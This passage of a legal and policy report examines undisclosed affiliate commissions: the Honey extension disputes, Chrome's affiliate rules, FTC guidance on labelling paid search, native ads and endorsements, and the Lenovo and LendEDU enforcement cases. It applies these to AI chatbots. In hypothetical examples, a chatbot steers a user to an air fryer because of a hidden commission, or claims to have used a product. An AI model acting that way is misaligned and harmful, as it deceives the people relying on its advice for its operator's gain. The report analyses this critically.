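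They had also claimed an invasion of privacy. MediaPost's *Honey Browser Extension Defeats Privacy Claim* (2026) quotes Pitts as answering that tracking their browsing was "the very purpose of the extension".

Even if the law allowed damages, the shopper would have difficulty proving her loss. She would have to show that a better coupon existed on the day she bought the grinder, that it would have worked for her order, and perhaps that she would have found it without Honey. Few shoppers keep that kind of evidence. A creator can show a loss more easily, by comparing a test purchase made with Honey to one made without it and counting the missing commission.

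Some users may still be able to sue despite the dismissal. MediaPost's *PayPal's Honey Users Want Appeals Court To Revive Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the UK users have appealed. Pitts is also overseeing *White v. PayPal Holdings*, a similar consumer case that began in Florida. Daily Journal's *Attorney prevails against PayPal in first oral argument over browser* (2026), apparently about that case, reports that Pitts allowed most of a consumer class action over Honey to go ahead in March, after PayPal failed to show that the consumers had agreed to arbitration.

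### Chrome's three conditions

Google acted before any of these rulings. As the operator of the Chrome Web Store, where Chrome's users get their extensions, it can remove an extension without proving that anyone lost money. Soares (2025), in *Chrome Web Store policy updates*, announced stricter rules on affiliate links on 11 March 2025, less than three months after MegaLag's video, and Google began to enforce them on 10 June. An extension may add or replace an affiliate link, code or cookie only if it meets three conditions:

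1. Disclosure: the developer must describe the affiliate programme prominently on the extension's page in the store, in its user interface and before installation.
2. User action: the user must take a related action before the extension applies each code, link or cookie. An extension may not keep inserting them in the background.
3. Direct benefit: the user must get something from it at that moment, such as a discount, cashback or a donation. A coupon extension that finds no coupon must not insert its affiliate link.

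The third condition addresses the case of the shopper who pressed "Got it" after Honey had found nothing. The second would have covered Brave's conduct if the policy applied to browsers as well as extensions. Google's extension policy lists, as one violation, adding an affiliate code to a web address without the user's explicit knowledge or a related action (Google, 2025).

Honey reportedly found an inexpensive way to meet the benefit condition. According to MegaLag's August 2026 video, as PPC Land summarises it, Honey switched on cashback at nearly all its partner stores, and the rate was between 0.1 and 1 percent at close to 70 percent of the stores with cashback. On the $100 grinder, a shopper would get between 10 cents and $1, and PayPal would keep between $4 and $4.90 of a 5 percent commission. The policy requires a benefit but sets no minimum, so 10 cents may well be enough.

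Google's rules also do little for the reviewer. They don't forbid an extension from replacing another affiliate's code if the user has taken a related action and gets something in return. Only the networks' stand-down rules forbid that. Shoppers must be able to learn that Honey takes part in affiliate programmes, but no one has to tell them that accepting 10 cents could cost the reviewer $5. Some shoppers would decline the 10 cents if they knew.

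### The networks' sanctions and their conflict of interest

The affiliate networks could enforce the stand-down rules themselves, and three of them acted within a ten-day period in January 2026, shortly after the creators filed their new complaint. The table is based on PPC Land's account.

| Network | Date | What the network said | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten Advertising | 12 January | Declined to comment publicly | Expelled Honey, cutting it off from about 2,000 merchants |
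| Impact.com | 16 January | Honey had not complied with its policies | Suspended Honey's account and removed it from the marketplace where affiliates find new merchants |
| Awin | 21 January | Honey had breached its policies for affiliates | Suspended payments and access to new programmes |

The statements Impact.com and Awin made after their investigations are the best evidence so far that Honey broke the rules, because they don't depend on MegaLag's analysis or on untested claims in a lawsuit. But neither statement shows how many commissions creators lost, and Awin said one of its own safeguards had materially reduced the risk of crediting the wrong affiliate.

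The penalties were milder than they first appear. Removing Honey from Impact.com's marketplace kept it from finding new partners there but did not end its existing partnerships. Awin, which gave Honey access to more than 16,000 merchants, stopped short of expelling it. Honey offered to give notice before changing how it stood down, and to pay for a network or an outside party to inspect the relevant source code. Rakuten had readmitted Honey by 6 May 2026, less than four months after expelling it. By then, Honey had adopted a free software package from Rakuten that detects when an extension should stand down.

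The number of stores partnered with Honey fell from roughly 35,000 in December 2024 to just over 28,000 in August 2026, according to tracking data shown in MegaLag's video, and Apple was among those that left. Honey's Chrome users fell from more than 20 million to 14 million by July 2025. Most of the drop in users came before any affiliate network had acted, so bad publicity probably drove away more users than the networks' sanctions did.

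The networks have a reason to be lenient, because they earn money from the affiliates they police. A network that expels a large extension loses its share of the many commissions the extension generates. The creators' complaint says that emails between Rakuten and PayPal show Honey repeatedly violating Rakuten's stand-down rules from July 2020 until at least May 2025. If that is correct, Rakuten knew of the problem for more than four years before MegaLag's video and expelled Honey only after the allegations became public.

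Rakuten's position is even more awkward because, according to Black, creators have also sued it over its own shopping extension. It competes with Honey for the last click while enforcing the rules on when Honey may claim that click. Its software package is still useful, because a stand-down rule written in code is easier to follow and audit than a clause in a contract. PPC Land points out that the package's value will depend on whether other networks publish their rules in a form it can read.

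## US guidance on labelling search ads, native ads and endorsements

Google's extension policy and the affiliate networks' stand-down rules bind only the companies that agree to them. In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act applies more generally. It forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", and is enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. Section 5 doesn't mention search engines, affiliates or chatbots, so the FTC has issued letters, statements and guides explaining how it interprets the ban for each new kind of advertising. An AI company that earns money from recommendations has to work out from these documents what to tell its users.

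### The deception test

The FTC set out its test for deception in a policy statement in 1983. A company's conduct is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company makes a representation, leaves something out or engages in some other practice.
2. This is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer decides, such as which product she buys.

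The FTC does not have to find anyone who was misled, because the test is only whether people are likely to be misled. Sayyed (2026), who used to run the FTC's policy planning office, confirms in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the company's motive does not matter either.

A hidden commission is usually an omission. A website that calls a coffee grinder "the best under $100" without disclosing its commission may be telling the truth about the grinder, but readers may assume that nobody paid for the choice. Sayyed explains that the FTC can prove an implied claim like this from its own reading if the meaning is reasonably clear from the words themselves. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that consumers understand the words that way. The FTC can presume that express claims are material, but it must take more care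 to show that some implied claims are. Vague boasts don't count as claims, and Sayyed would include AI slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" among them.

Section 5 binds companies, as do the formal rules the FTC adopts, such as a 2024 rule against fake reviews that carries civil penalties. The FTC's letters, guides and policy statements only explain how it expects to apply the law. Judges may find the agency's reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it. *The Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), by the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, cites Supreme Court decisions on this point. A company therefore does not break the law merely by ignoring the FTC's advice on labels. To stop the company, the FTC must bring a case, as it did against the computer maker Lenovo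 and the loan-comparison site LendEDU, and be ready to prove that the conduct was deceptive.

### Search results: the letters of 2002 and 2013

In July 2001 Commercial Alert, an advocacy group, complained to the FTC that seven companies, including Microsoft and AOL Time Warner, were putting advertisements into search results without telling users. FTC staff replied on 27 June 2002 in a letter titled *Complaint Requesting Investigation of Various Internet Search Engine Companies for Paid Placement* (2002). They did not recommend action against the seven companies, but said this did not mean the practices were legal. They also wrote to search companies about what to disclose in future.

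The staff argued that search engines had historically ranked sites by relevance, so a reasonable person would expect the top result to be there because it suited the query. A search engine that sold that position without saying so could mislead people. The staff treated this as a new case of an old principle that keeps advertising separate from editorial content, so that people know "when they are being solicited, as opposed to being impartially informed".

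The disclosure a search engine had to make depended on what it sold. In "paid placement", a shop pays to appear higher in the results, and the staff wanted a label making clear that the shop had paid for its position. In "paid inclusion", a shop pays to get into the search engine's index, or to get there sooner. This can benefit users by giving them more results, so the staff asked only for a clear explanation that users could easily find. But if the payments distorted the ranking, the staff wanted the search engine to disclose this prominently.

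The seven companies ran twelve search sites, and eleven already set paid results apart from the rest, but the wording of the labels was often a problem. The staff approved of "Sponsored Links" but found "Spotlight", "Resources" and "Partner Search Results" too ambiguous. They recommended judging a label by its prominence, its placement, how easy it was to understand, and how close it was to the result it described.

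They had little evidence on whether payment mattered to searchers. In a national survey by Consumers Union, 60 percent of American internet users had not heard that some search engines took fees to list sites more prominently. Once they knew, 80 percent said it was important for a search engine to disclose this. But 56 percent said that disclosure would not affect whether they used the search engine, and only 30 percent said they would use it less. Someone may keep using a search engine while trusting its paid results less, so the last two figures don't show that payment is immaterial.

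#### Why a second letter was needed

Search engines followed the advice at first, but their labels became harder to see. In 2012 a writer for the trade website Search Engine Land complained to the FTC, in *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance*, that the industry had forgotten or was ignoring the guidelines. Two industry groups also wrote to the FTC. In June 2013 the FTC announced that its staff had sent new letters to seven general search engines, including Google, Bing and Yahoo, and to 17 that specialised in shopping, travel or local business.

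Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry* (2013) reports that FTC staff complained that the shading behind ads had become much less visible and the text of the labels had shrunk. The staff also cited a 2012 survey by Aaron Wall of SEO Book, a firm that helps websites rise in search results. Wall showed web users a sample page of results (Marketplace, 2013), and about half the time they did not recognise that it contained ads (Search Engine Land, *FTC Updates Search Engine Ad Disclosure Guidelines After "Decline In Compliance"*). The figure is only a rough guide, because people may pay less attention to a sample page than to a search of their own, and Wall's trade competes with paid results for clicks. But Wall was right to test whether people noticed the ads, because a label does little good if half of them miss it.

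The staff recommended more prominent shading, a clear border around ads, or both. They also wanted a text label that unambiguously identified a result as an ad, in type large enough to notice. The label should appear directly in front of the ad or in the upper left corner of a block of ads, and the search engine should use the same word throughout. A search engine that answered by voice should identify ads aloud, at a volume and pace that ordinary listeners could follow.

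The staff also wrote in the letters that paid results should be clearly distinguishable from unpaid ones whatever form search took "now or in the future". They gave the example of a social network that recommends restaurants its user's friends have enjoyed. If a restaurant paid to be on the list or to move up it, the network should label that recommendation as advertising. An AI assistant is similar because it gives the user personal suggestions without showing a conventional page of results.

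In a less conspicuous change, the 2013 letter described any result that a search engine included or ranked even partly because of payment as "a form of advertising". In 2002 the staff had treated paid inclusion more leniently than paid placement. Mary Engle, the FTC's associate director for advertising practices, told Search Engine Land that a shopping site that listed only paying shops would not have to label every entry, provided that users could tell everything on the page was there because someone had paid. "Putting a little tiny word 'ad' on the page isn't going to be sufficient," she added. In her cover letter to the specialised search engines, Engle (2013) also let them either label the ads or make clear in some other way that the results depended partly on payment.

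### Native advertising: when the format misleads

The FTC's commissioners issued the *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* in December 2015. It carries more weight than the search letters, which came from FTC staff, but neither is binding. The statement covers native advertising, which is paid content made to look like the unpaid content around it, such as an article about kitchen equipment that an appliance maker commissioned for a news site.

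The Commission's main point was that an ad's format can deceive people even if everything it says about the product is true. People read a news article less sceptically than a sales pitch, which they may not choose to read at all. If they mistake an ad for an article, they have been misled about who is speaking. The FTC had applied this principle well before the internet made native advertising common. The 2002 letter cites a 1993 case about an infomercial presented as an independent television programme and a 1996 case about an ad that looked like a magazine article.

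The Commission judges whether an ad's format misleads by the overall impression it leaves on a reasonable consumer. It considers how closely the ad resembles the unpaid content in its writing, speech or design, and how easily people can tell them apart. Some ads are obvious enough to need no label, but the label must be clearer the more an ad resembles the unpaid content.

If a headline on a news site looks like a link to an article but leads to an ad, a label on the page that opens comes too late, because the reader has already clicked under a false impression. According to the guide for businesses that accompanied the statement, readers are likely to understand "Ad" and "Advertisement", but "Promoted" is ambiguous. Even "Sponsored by" followed by a company's name can mislead, because readers may think the company financed the article without influencing it.

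### Endorsements and what an affiliate must say

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in July 2023, define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to think reflects the opinions, beliefs, findings or experience of someone other than the seller. A review that praises a grinder and links to a shop that pays the reviewer a commission clearly fits this definition.

Under the Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides, an endorser must disclose any material connection to the seller, meaning one that might affect how much weight people give the recommendation and that they would not reasonably expect. Material connections can include payment, free products, family relationships and the mere possibility of being paid. The duty applies even if only a significant minority of the audience does not know about or expect the connection. Endorsers do not have to say how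 much they earn, but they must tell readers enough to judge whether the connection matters.

The FTC's staff have published answers to common questions about the Guides, including some from affiliates. The staff suggest a plain sentence saying that the writer gets a commission on purchases made through the links. Readers should be able to see it together with the recommendation and the link. An "About us" page is the wrong place for it, and so is the bottom of the review, because some readers won't scroll that far. The words "affiliate link" may not be enough by themselves, because many people don't know what an affiliate is.

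In the 2023 revision, the Commission said that a disclosure must be difficult to miss and easy to understand, and should be unavoidable online. If the recommendation is spoken, the disclosure should be spoken too.

#### Can software be an endorser?

The 2023 revision also says an endorser "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution". The words "appear to be" cover endorsers who do not exist, such as invented reviewers and computer-generated influencers. A chatbot with a name, a face and a chatty manner might count for the same reason.

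A plain assistant less obviously appears to be an individual, but the company that runs it is an institution, and people may well take the assistant's recommendation as the company's own finding. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), written by three lawyers at a technology policy think tank, comes close to this view when it argues that the developers of AI systems speak through the systems' answers. The argument is meant to win constitutional protection for developers, but it also makes it harder for a developer to say that nobody endorsed anything.

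Other parts of the Guides are a poor fit for software. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion, and an endorser who claims to have used a product must have used it. A chatbot that claims to have used a product deceives its user whether or not it earns a commission, and disclosing the commission would not fix that. The FTC is not known to have brought a case that treats a chatbot as an endorser. It may never need to, because under the Guides advertisers and intermediaries can be liable as well as endorsers, and Section 5 applies to the company behind the chatbot regardless.

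### One air fryer recommendation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an air fryer under $100 for two people. The chatbot recommends the Crispo 4, a model invented for this example, says that it cooks evenly and is easy to clean, and links to a shop that sells it for $89. The link contains the chatbot company's referral code. If the user buys the air fryer, the shop pays the company a 5 percent commission, or $4.45, which the chatbot's answer does not disclose.

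What the company should disclose depends partly on whether and how payment influenced the recommendation. The chatbot may have picked the Crispo 4 on its merits, with the company's software adding the code afterwards. It may have picked the Crispo 4 over a better air fryer because the commission was higher. Or the manufacturer may have paid a flat fee for the recommendation, in which case the link contains no code. The table gives a plausible reading of each set of guidance, though the FTC wrote none of it with this example in mind.

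| Payment | Search letters | Native advertising statement | Endorsement Guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, with no effect on the choice | Probably no label | Doubtful | Disclose the commission |
| Commission that decided the choice | Label as an ad | Probably label as an ad | Disclose the commission and probably its effect |
| Flat fee for the recommendation | Label as an ad | Label as an ad | Disclose the payment |

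The search letters fit this case because the user is looking for a product and expects the chatbot to choose by relevance. They also apply to any form of search. But their practical advice is written for a list of results, where a search engine can put a border around only the ads. The chatbot has given one recommendation in its own prose, and there may be no unpaid result to compare it with. The payment may also have affected the reasons it gave, such as "cooks evenly", and a small "Ad" beside the link would not tell the user whether those reasons were part of the ad.

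The native advertising statement is better suited to a chatbot's prose, where a paid sentence can look exactly like the unpaid sentences around it. The statement is harder to apply to a commission that did not influence the choice. In that case, no advertiser wrote the answer or paid for the praise, and the user would have got the same recommendation without the commission. Labelling the whole answer "Advertisement" would wrongly suggest that the manufacturer had bought it.

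For that version, the Endorsement Guides offer the most accurate wording: "We earn a commission if you buy through this link." That wording would be too weak if the recommendation had been based on the commission. Under the Guides, a disclosure should give readers enough information to judge the significance of the connection, which here should include its effect on the recommendation.

None of the guidance covers later turns in a conversation. If the user asks ten minutes later whether the Crispo 4 is noisy, the disclosure may have scrolled out of sight, and the company still earns $4.45 if the answer reassures her. The staff advise affiliates to keep the disclosure next to the recommendation, which suggests that a chatbot should repeat it whenever it promotes the product again. A voice assistant would have to say it aloud each time, which would be tedious but consistent with the 2013 letter.

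The deception test applies more easily than any of these documents. The company did not disclose the commission, users may well assume that nobody paid for the recommendation, and many would give the advice less weight if they knew. The person who asked about air fryers relied on the chatbot to make the choice. Brave's referral code is a harder case for the FTC because it came without a recommendation, and it is difficult to identify a decision it affected.

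### What the FTC has said about AI answers

FTC staff attorney Atleson addressed paid AI answers directly in *The Luring Test*, a post on the agency's business blog dated 1 May 2023. The post warned companies about using generative AI to influence what people buy. In passages quoted by The Fashion Law, Atleson wrote that "it should always be clear that an ad is an ad" and that AI output should distinguish clearly between organic and paid content. He added that users should know when an AI product favours one company's site, services or goods "because of a commercial relationship". That phrase is broad enough to cover a commission as well as a conventional ad, provided that the commission influenced the answer.

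In June 2024, Atleson's *Succor Borne Every Minute* discussed chatbots that people treat as companions or advisers. Fox Rothschild's *The FTC Enters the Chat* (2024) lists a warning against inserting ads into a chat without making clear that they are paid for. According to Perkins Coie, another law firm, Atleson's post also advised companies not to design bots that steer people to affiliated businesses. That goes further than a duty to label, because it advises against the steering even if companies disclose it.

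The status of these posts is now uncertain. The FTC once celebrated *The Luring Test* on its website, after an Aspen Institute programme named it one of the year's best pieces of writing on AI. In March 2025, however, WIRED reported that the agency had removed more than 300 business blog posts from the Biden years, when Atleson wrote both of his. The FTC is not known to have rejected what he said about paid answers, but companies no longer have a clear sign that its current leaders agree. A staff attorney's blog post never bound anyone, so removing one doesn't change the law. The 2013 search letter supports much the same conclusion about labels, and Section 5 supports it even without guidance.

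#### The draft policy statement of July 2026

The current Commission's most detailed account of what users may expect from AI answers concerns politics. On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the agency to issue such a statement, and the Commission voted 2–0 to publish the draft. Sayyed notes that the draft's examples all concern causes such as "equity" and the correction of "historical injustices".

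Its reasoning would nonetheless apply to hidden commissions. As PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains, AI companies advertise their systems as giving the best answer they can, and consumers believe them. A company that secretly designs its system to pursue another goal while still advertising it this way may therefore be deceiving its users. Unintentional software errors do not count as deception. Section 5 prohibits deception "[w]hether motivated by profit, shaping public opinion, or anything else", according to a passage of the draft quoted by Szóka and colleagues. The same argument applies if a chatbot recommends the Crispo 4 because it earns a higher commission and the chatbot's maker advertises impartial advice.

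The Commission would let companies avoid the problem through disclosure. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces a passage saying that a company must make clear when it puts other objectives ahead of those its users requested or would expect. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and a notice that appears once and is then available only in fine print probably would not be either. PPC Land adds that the disclosure must become more prominent and persistent the further the system departs from what people expect. For a paid recommendation, this suggests putting a notice in the answer itself.

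Public comments closed on 31 July 2026. The FTC had not said whether or when it would issue a final version, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). Even a final statement would create no new legal duty. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. A specific duty to label paid answers would have to come from a formal rule or from Congress, where the proposed AI Advertising Disclosure Act addresses the subject.

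Critics of the draft argue that it violates the First Amendment, but their objections are much weaker against a rule on paid answers. Szóka and colleagues oppose federal policing of bias in AI systems but accept that product advice based on a hidden financial interest "may, of course, be deceptive", and cite the 2013 search letter as support. They distinguish commercial speech, which the FTC may regulate, from the rest of what a chatbot writes.

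The content of the disclosure also matters, because courts generally allow the government to require factual, uncontroversial statements in commercial settings. Public Knowledge and its partners object to making a company announce that it has put ideology before accuracy, because that forces it to describe its own values in the government's terms. A disclosure that the company earns $4.45 on an air fryer would instead state a plain fact.

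The draft cites a figure that more than 90 percent of users accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this shows how much people rely on the answers, not what they believe about how the systems work. That objection does apply to paid recommendations, so the FTC might need evidence that users expect a chatbot's recommendations to be unpaid. In 2002 its staff inferred that users expected this of search engines, because search engines had ranked results by relevance before they sold positions. A chatbot company could reply that people now know most free services carry advertising. But if the company shows clearly marked ads below its answers, users have more reason to think that nobody paid for the answers themselves.

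## Two enforcement cases: Lenovo's ad-inserting software and LendEDU's paid rankings

In 2017, the FTC used Section 5 against Lenovo, a computer maker whose laptops inserted ads into web pages. In 2020, it used Section 5 against LendEDU, a website that compares student loans and other financial products, for selling places in its rankings. Both companies settled, so no judge decided whether the FTC was right. The cases are still more informative than the agency's guidance in one respect, because the FTC must state in a complaint exactly which conduct it considers illegal.

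### Shopping ads on other companies' pages

In August 2014 Lenovo began selling some laptops in the US with a preinstalled program called VisualDiscovery, developed by Superfish, a company in Palo Alto. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the program showed pop-up ads whenever a shopper moved her cursor over a picture of a product on a shopping site. If she was looking at owl pendants on Amazon, the pop-ups advertised similar pendants sold by Superfish's retail partners. Unlike Brave's referral code, which mainly changed who could claim a commission, VisualDiscovery changed which products the shopper saw.

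More than 750,000 people in the US bought a laptop with the program on it. Lenovo did not mention it before the sale, so few of them could have known it was there. It ran all the time, with no icon on the desktop and no entry in the main list of programs. The first time a buyer visited a shopping site, a pop-up appeared once with the message that VisualDiscovery "lets you discover visually similar products and best prices while you shop". She could opt out through a small link at the bottom, but clicking the "x" to close the pop-up, or clicking anywhere else on the screen, opted her in.

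### Why the charges concerned security

The FTC objected mainly to the way the program delivered its ads. Lenovo wanted them to appear in every browser on the laptop, including any that the buyer installed later. To achieve this, Superfish changed its software so that it ran as a "man-in-the-middle", a program that sits between the browser and the websites it visits and handles everything they send each other. Many sites encrypt this traffic and prove their identity to the browser with a digital certificate. VisualDiscovery got around the encryption in three steps:

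1. It installed its own master certificate in the laptop's operating system, so browsers trusted any certificate that VisualDiscovery signed.
2. When the user opened an encrypted site, it replaced the site's certificate with one of its own.
3. It decrypted the traffic and encrypted it again before passing it on, while the browser and the site each behaved as if they had a direct connection.

The program could therefore see passwords, medical information and bank account numbers, though it sent Superfish only a smaller set of data, such as the addresses of the pages people visited. Outsiders were a greater danger because VisualDiscovery did not properly check the certificates it replaced, so users might get no warning when they opened a fake banking site. Every affected laptop also had the same encryption key with the same password, "komodia". Security researchers cracked the password in less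 than an hour, and an attacker who did the same could target every affected laptop.

The FTC charged Lenovo on three counts:

1. Deception: Lenovo told users that the program would help them find similar products at the best prices, but did not adequately disclose that it intercepted their communications with every website and sent browsing data to Superfish.
2. Unfairness: Lenovo installed software that did these things without adequate notice or consent.
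3. Unfairness: Lenovo failed to take reasonable steps to find and fix the security risks.

None of the counts alleges that Lenovo hid the ads. WSGR Data Advisor (2017), a law firm's publication, summarises the first count as if it did, but the complaint's wording covers only the interception and the data collection. The complaint also does not discuss what retailers paid Superfish or whether Lenovo received a share.

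Lenovo could have shown ads without the worst of the security problems. After a researcher reported problems with encrypted sites in September 2014, Lenovo began installing a second version in December that did not run on those sites. It did not update laptops with the first version, which more than half of buyers received. If Lenovo had sold only the second version, the FTC would have had a much weaker security case, and it might never have brought a case over the ads.

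### An order that went further than the charges

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2017) nonetheless bars Lenovo from preinstalling software that inserts ads into people's browsing unless the user agrees before it first runs. Lenovo or the software's maker must tell the user that the program displays ads, how often and in what circumstances, in a notice separate from the licence agreement and the privacy policy. The user must then actively authorise the program, so merely closing a pop-up should no longer count as consent. Lenovo must also give users a way to withdraw consent and remove the software.

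The order also requires a security programme, with outside assessments every two years for 20 years. Lenovo neither admitted nor denied the allegations. *Lenovo to pay $3.5M in settlement over preloaded software* (2017) reports that the company paid $3.5 million in a settlement with federal officials and 32 states. That is less than $5 for each laptop sold with the ad-inserting software. The FTC (2017) made the order final that December without changing it.

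The order is a limited model for paid recommendations. It requires Lenovo to disclose that there are ads, but not who pays for them or how much. It also exempts browsers, though not browser add-ons, from the consent requirement. If Lenovo preinstalled a browser that added referral codes to typed addresses, as Brave's did in 2020, the order would not require Lenovo to ask the user first.

### Half-truths and pure omissions

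The two commissioners who approved the settlement disagreed about whether Lenovo's failure to mention the ads was itself deceptive. In passages quoted by WRAL TechWire, Terrell McSweeny argued that Lenovo had not told buyers about the pop-up ads or about how much the program slowed their browsing, and that "these omissions were deceptive". In a test by Superfish, the program had reduced download speeds by almost 25 percent. McSweeny wanted the FTC to add both omissions to the first count.

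Acting Chairman Maureen Ohlhausen opposed this. *Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen* (2017) explains that the FTC generally treats a failure to disclose as deceptive in only two situations. The more common is a half-truth, in which a seller says something true but doesn't correct the misleading impression it creates. Her example is a seller of sugar pills who truthfully says that many people who take them don't die of cancer, which suggests that the pills help.

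Less often, silence alone misleads buyers. Anyone who offers a product for sale implies that it is reasonably fit for its purpose and free of gross safety hazards. Ohlhausen gives the example of a dealer who sells a normal-looking car without mentioning that it cannot go faster than 35 miles per hour. The dealer has deceived the buyer, because people expect a car to reach highway speeds.

In a pure omission, by contrast, the seller says nothing about the matter, and the silence implies nothing in particular. A shop tells a half-truth if it advertises a coffee grinder as "quiet on the low setting" without adding that it is deafening on the setting most people use. If the shop never mentions noise, it has probably made a pure omission, since buyers have widely different expectations about how loud grinders are.

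The distinction comes from *International Harvester*, a 1984 FTC decision about tractors that could spray hot fuel when the operator opened the fuel cap. WSGR Data Advisor reports that the FTC found about 90 such incidents, including 12 serious injuries and one death. The agency gave two reasons for not treating pure omissions as deception. Consumers can be mistaken about almost anything, so the category would have no limit. A company may also have stayed silent without intending anything by it, and then there is no reason to assume an order would help.

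A pure omission can still be illegal if it is unfair, but the FTC then has more to prove. It must show that the omission causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. International Harvester's omission was unfair under this test because the company knew of the danger and a warning would have cost little. Ohlhausen worried that the FTC could escape the higher burden Congress had set by relabeling unfair omissions as deceptive.

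#### Had Lenovo disclosed the ads?

Ohlhausen accepted that Lenovo should have disclosed the interception, which created a hazard nobody would expect. She gave three reasons for treating the ads differently. Lenovo had disclosed that the program would introduce advertising, though it could have done so better. If people have any expectations of advertising software, they probably expect it to be intrusive. The ads, however irritating, did not make the program unfit for its intended use.

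The first reason is weak. The pop-up mentioned similar products and best prices, but its main text did not identify the products as ads. A shopper could easily have thought that VisualDiscovery compared the whole market, when the products came from Superfish's partners.

The second depends on which product the buyer had expectations about. Ohlhausen asked what people expect of advertising software, but Lenovo's customers had bought laptops, and most did not know that advertising software came with them. McSweeny considered what people expect of a computer. WSGR Data Advisor quotes her view that the program "would alter the very Internet experience for which most consumers buy a computer". Her starting point seems better, but it might not have won her the argument, because a laptop that shows unwanted ads still works and the rule about silence protects only minimum expectations.

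McSweeny's position would have been stronger if the FTC had relied on the pop-up's own words. Ohlhausen noted that the first count already alleged a half-truth, but she treated McSweeny's argument as one about minimum expectations. The FTC could instead have alleged that the promise of "best prices" was misleading without a clear statement that the program showed ads from selected retailers. It would not have needed to decide what people expect of laptops in general.

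WSGR Data Advisor sides largely with Ohlhausen, reasoning that preinstalled marketing software is so common that a reasonable buyer should expect it. This is fair if buyers know about the practice. If they don't, the argument makes hidden advertising easier to defend as more companies do it. AI companies could make a similar argument once enough assistants earn commissions.

The settlement did not resolve the disagreement. Both commissioners voted for the complaint as written, and the order's requirement to disclose ads applies only to Lenovo.

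### How LendEDU sold its rankings

LendEDU had much less room to argue about what its silence implied, because it had told visitors that nobody could buy a better ranking. Its website ranked lenders, gave them star ratings and listed their interest rates in tables. According to the FTC, it called these ratings "completely objective and not influenced by compensation in any way".

The company's emails and contracts contradicted its claims. The table shows four lenders' dealings with LendEDU, based on passages of the FTC's complaint reproduced in *FTC Finalizes Settlement in LendEDU Case Related to Deceptive Rankings*. Letters stand for lenders the passages do not name.

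| Lender | What LendEDU asked for or offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | $9.50 per click to return from third place to first | Agreed to pay $8.50 and got first place |
| A, later | $16 per click to stay first | Agreed to pay $15 and stayed first |
| B | Third place for $16 per click | Accepted and moved up from fourth |
| C | Third place, and later second place at a higher price | Paid for both |
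| D | A higher payment to stay second | Refused and fell to fifth or lower |

The FTC's blog post on the case puts the later request to Lender A at $16.50. Lender B's contract promised it a ranking "[n]o lower than position 3", which is unusually direct evidence that payment affected the rankings. LendEDU could not plausibly say that it ranked lenders on merit and that the best ones happened to be paying, because it had promised the position in advance, regardless of what its reviewers might later think of the loans.

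Lender D's drop in the rankings matters as much to borrowers as the other lenders' rise. Suppose D offers a rate half a percentage point lower than A's. A borrower who needs $30,000 and chooses A because it ranks first pays about $150 more in interest in the first year. She could not have learned from the page that D had recently ranked second, or that it dropped because it refused to pay more.

LendEDU told visitors nothing about the payments until mid-2016, when it added fine print at the bottom of the site saying that it "may be compensated through third party advertisers". Around March 2019, after learning of the FTC's investigation, it listed the companies that might be paying it elsewhere on the site. The FTC said consumers were unlikely to see either notice. The first was also too vague to correct the claim of objectivity, since a site can take money from advertisers without letting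 them buy its rankings.

The FTC also accused LendEDU of faking praise for itself. Of its 126 Trustpilot reviews, 111 came from employees or their friends, family and other associates. One invented customer on LendEDU's own site was named Sophia Loren.

#### The charges and the money

The complaint charged LendEDU and three of its officers with falsely saying that payment did not influence the rankings and, separately, with failing to disclose adequately that it did. A third charge covered the fake reviews. The second charge is the most relevant to companies that make no promise of objectivity. But LendEDU had made such a promise, so the case does not show whether the FTC could have won on the missing disclosure alone.

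According to the FTC's *LendEDU; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2020), the order, like Lenovo's, forbids similar misrepresentations and requires disclosure. LendEDU must go further than Lenovo by disclosing how payment influences what its website says about the companies it covers. The Lenovo order requires notice of the ads and of when and how often they appear, but not of how payment affects them. LendEDU and the three officers also had to pay $350,000, for which each of them was liable. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, and when the FTC announced the settlement, each violation of a final order could cost up to $43,280.

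The payment surprised some lawyers. In *MLex's Push for tough penalties by Chopra, Slaughter pays off in LendEDU case*, Amy Ralph Mudge of the law firm BakerHostetler agreed that the alleged conduct was illegal but thought it almost impossible to connect to any consumer's loss. Andrew Smith, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, answered that selling rankings was LendEDU's business model, so its revenue came from the deception. He could therefore justify the settlement by what the company had earned, without showing what consumers had lost. Honey's users had failed in court partly because they could not connect PayPal's commissions to their own losses.

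### Which case a paid assistant resembles

In the earlier example, a chatbot recommends the Crispo 4 air fryer for $89, and its maker earns $4.45 if the user buys it. If the maker has promised independent answers, as OpenAI has for ChatGPT, but a commission decides which air fryer the chatbot picks, the maker is in LendEDU's position. The FTC would have to prove that the promise was false and likely to affect users' decisions, but it would not have to establish what users had assumed about payment. If the promise is true, there is no such violation. The wording of the promise also matters. LendEDU ruled out the influence of compensation "in any way", while a promise only that advertisers cannot influence answers may not cover commissions on sales.

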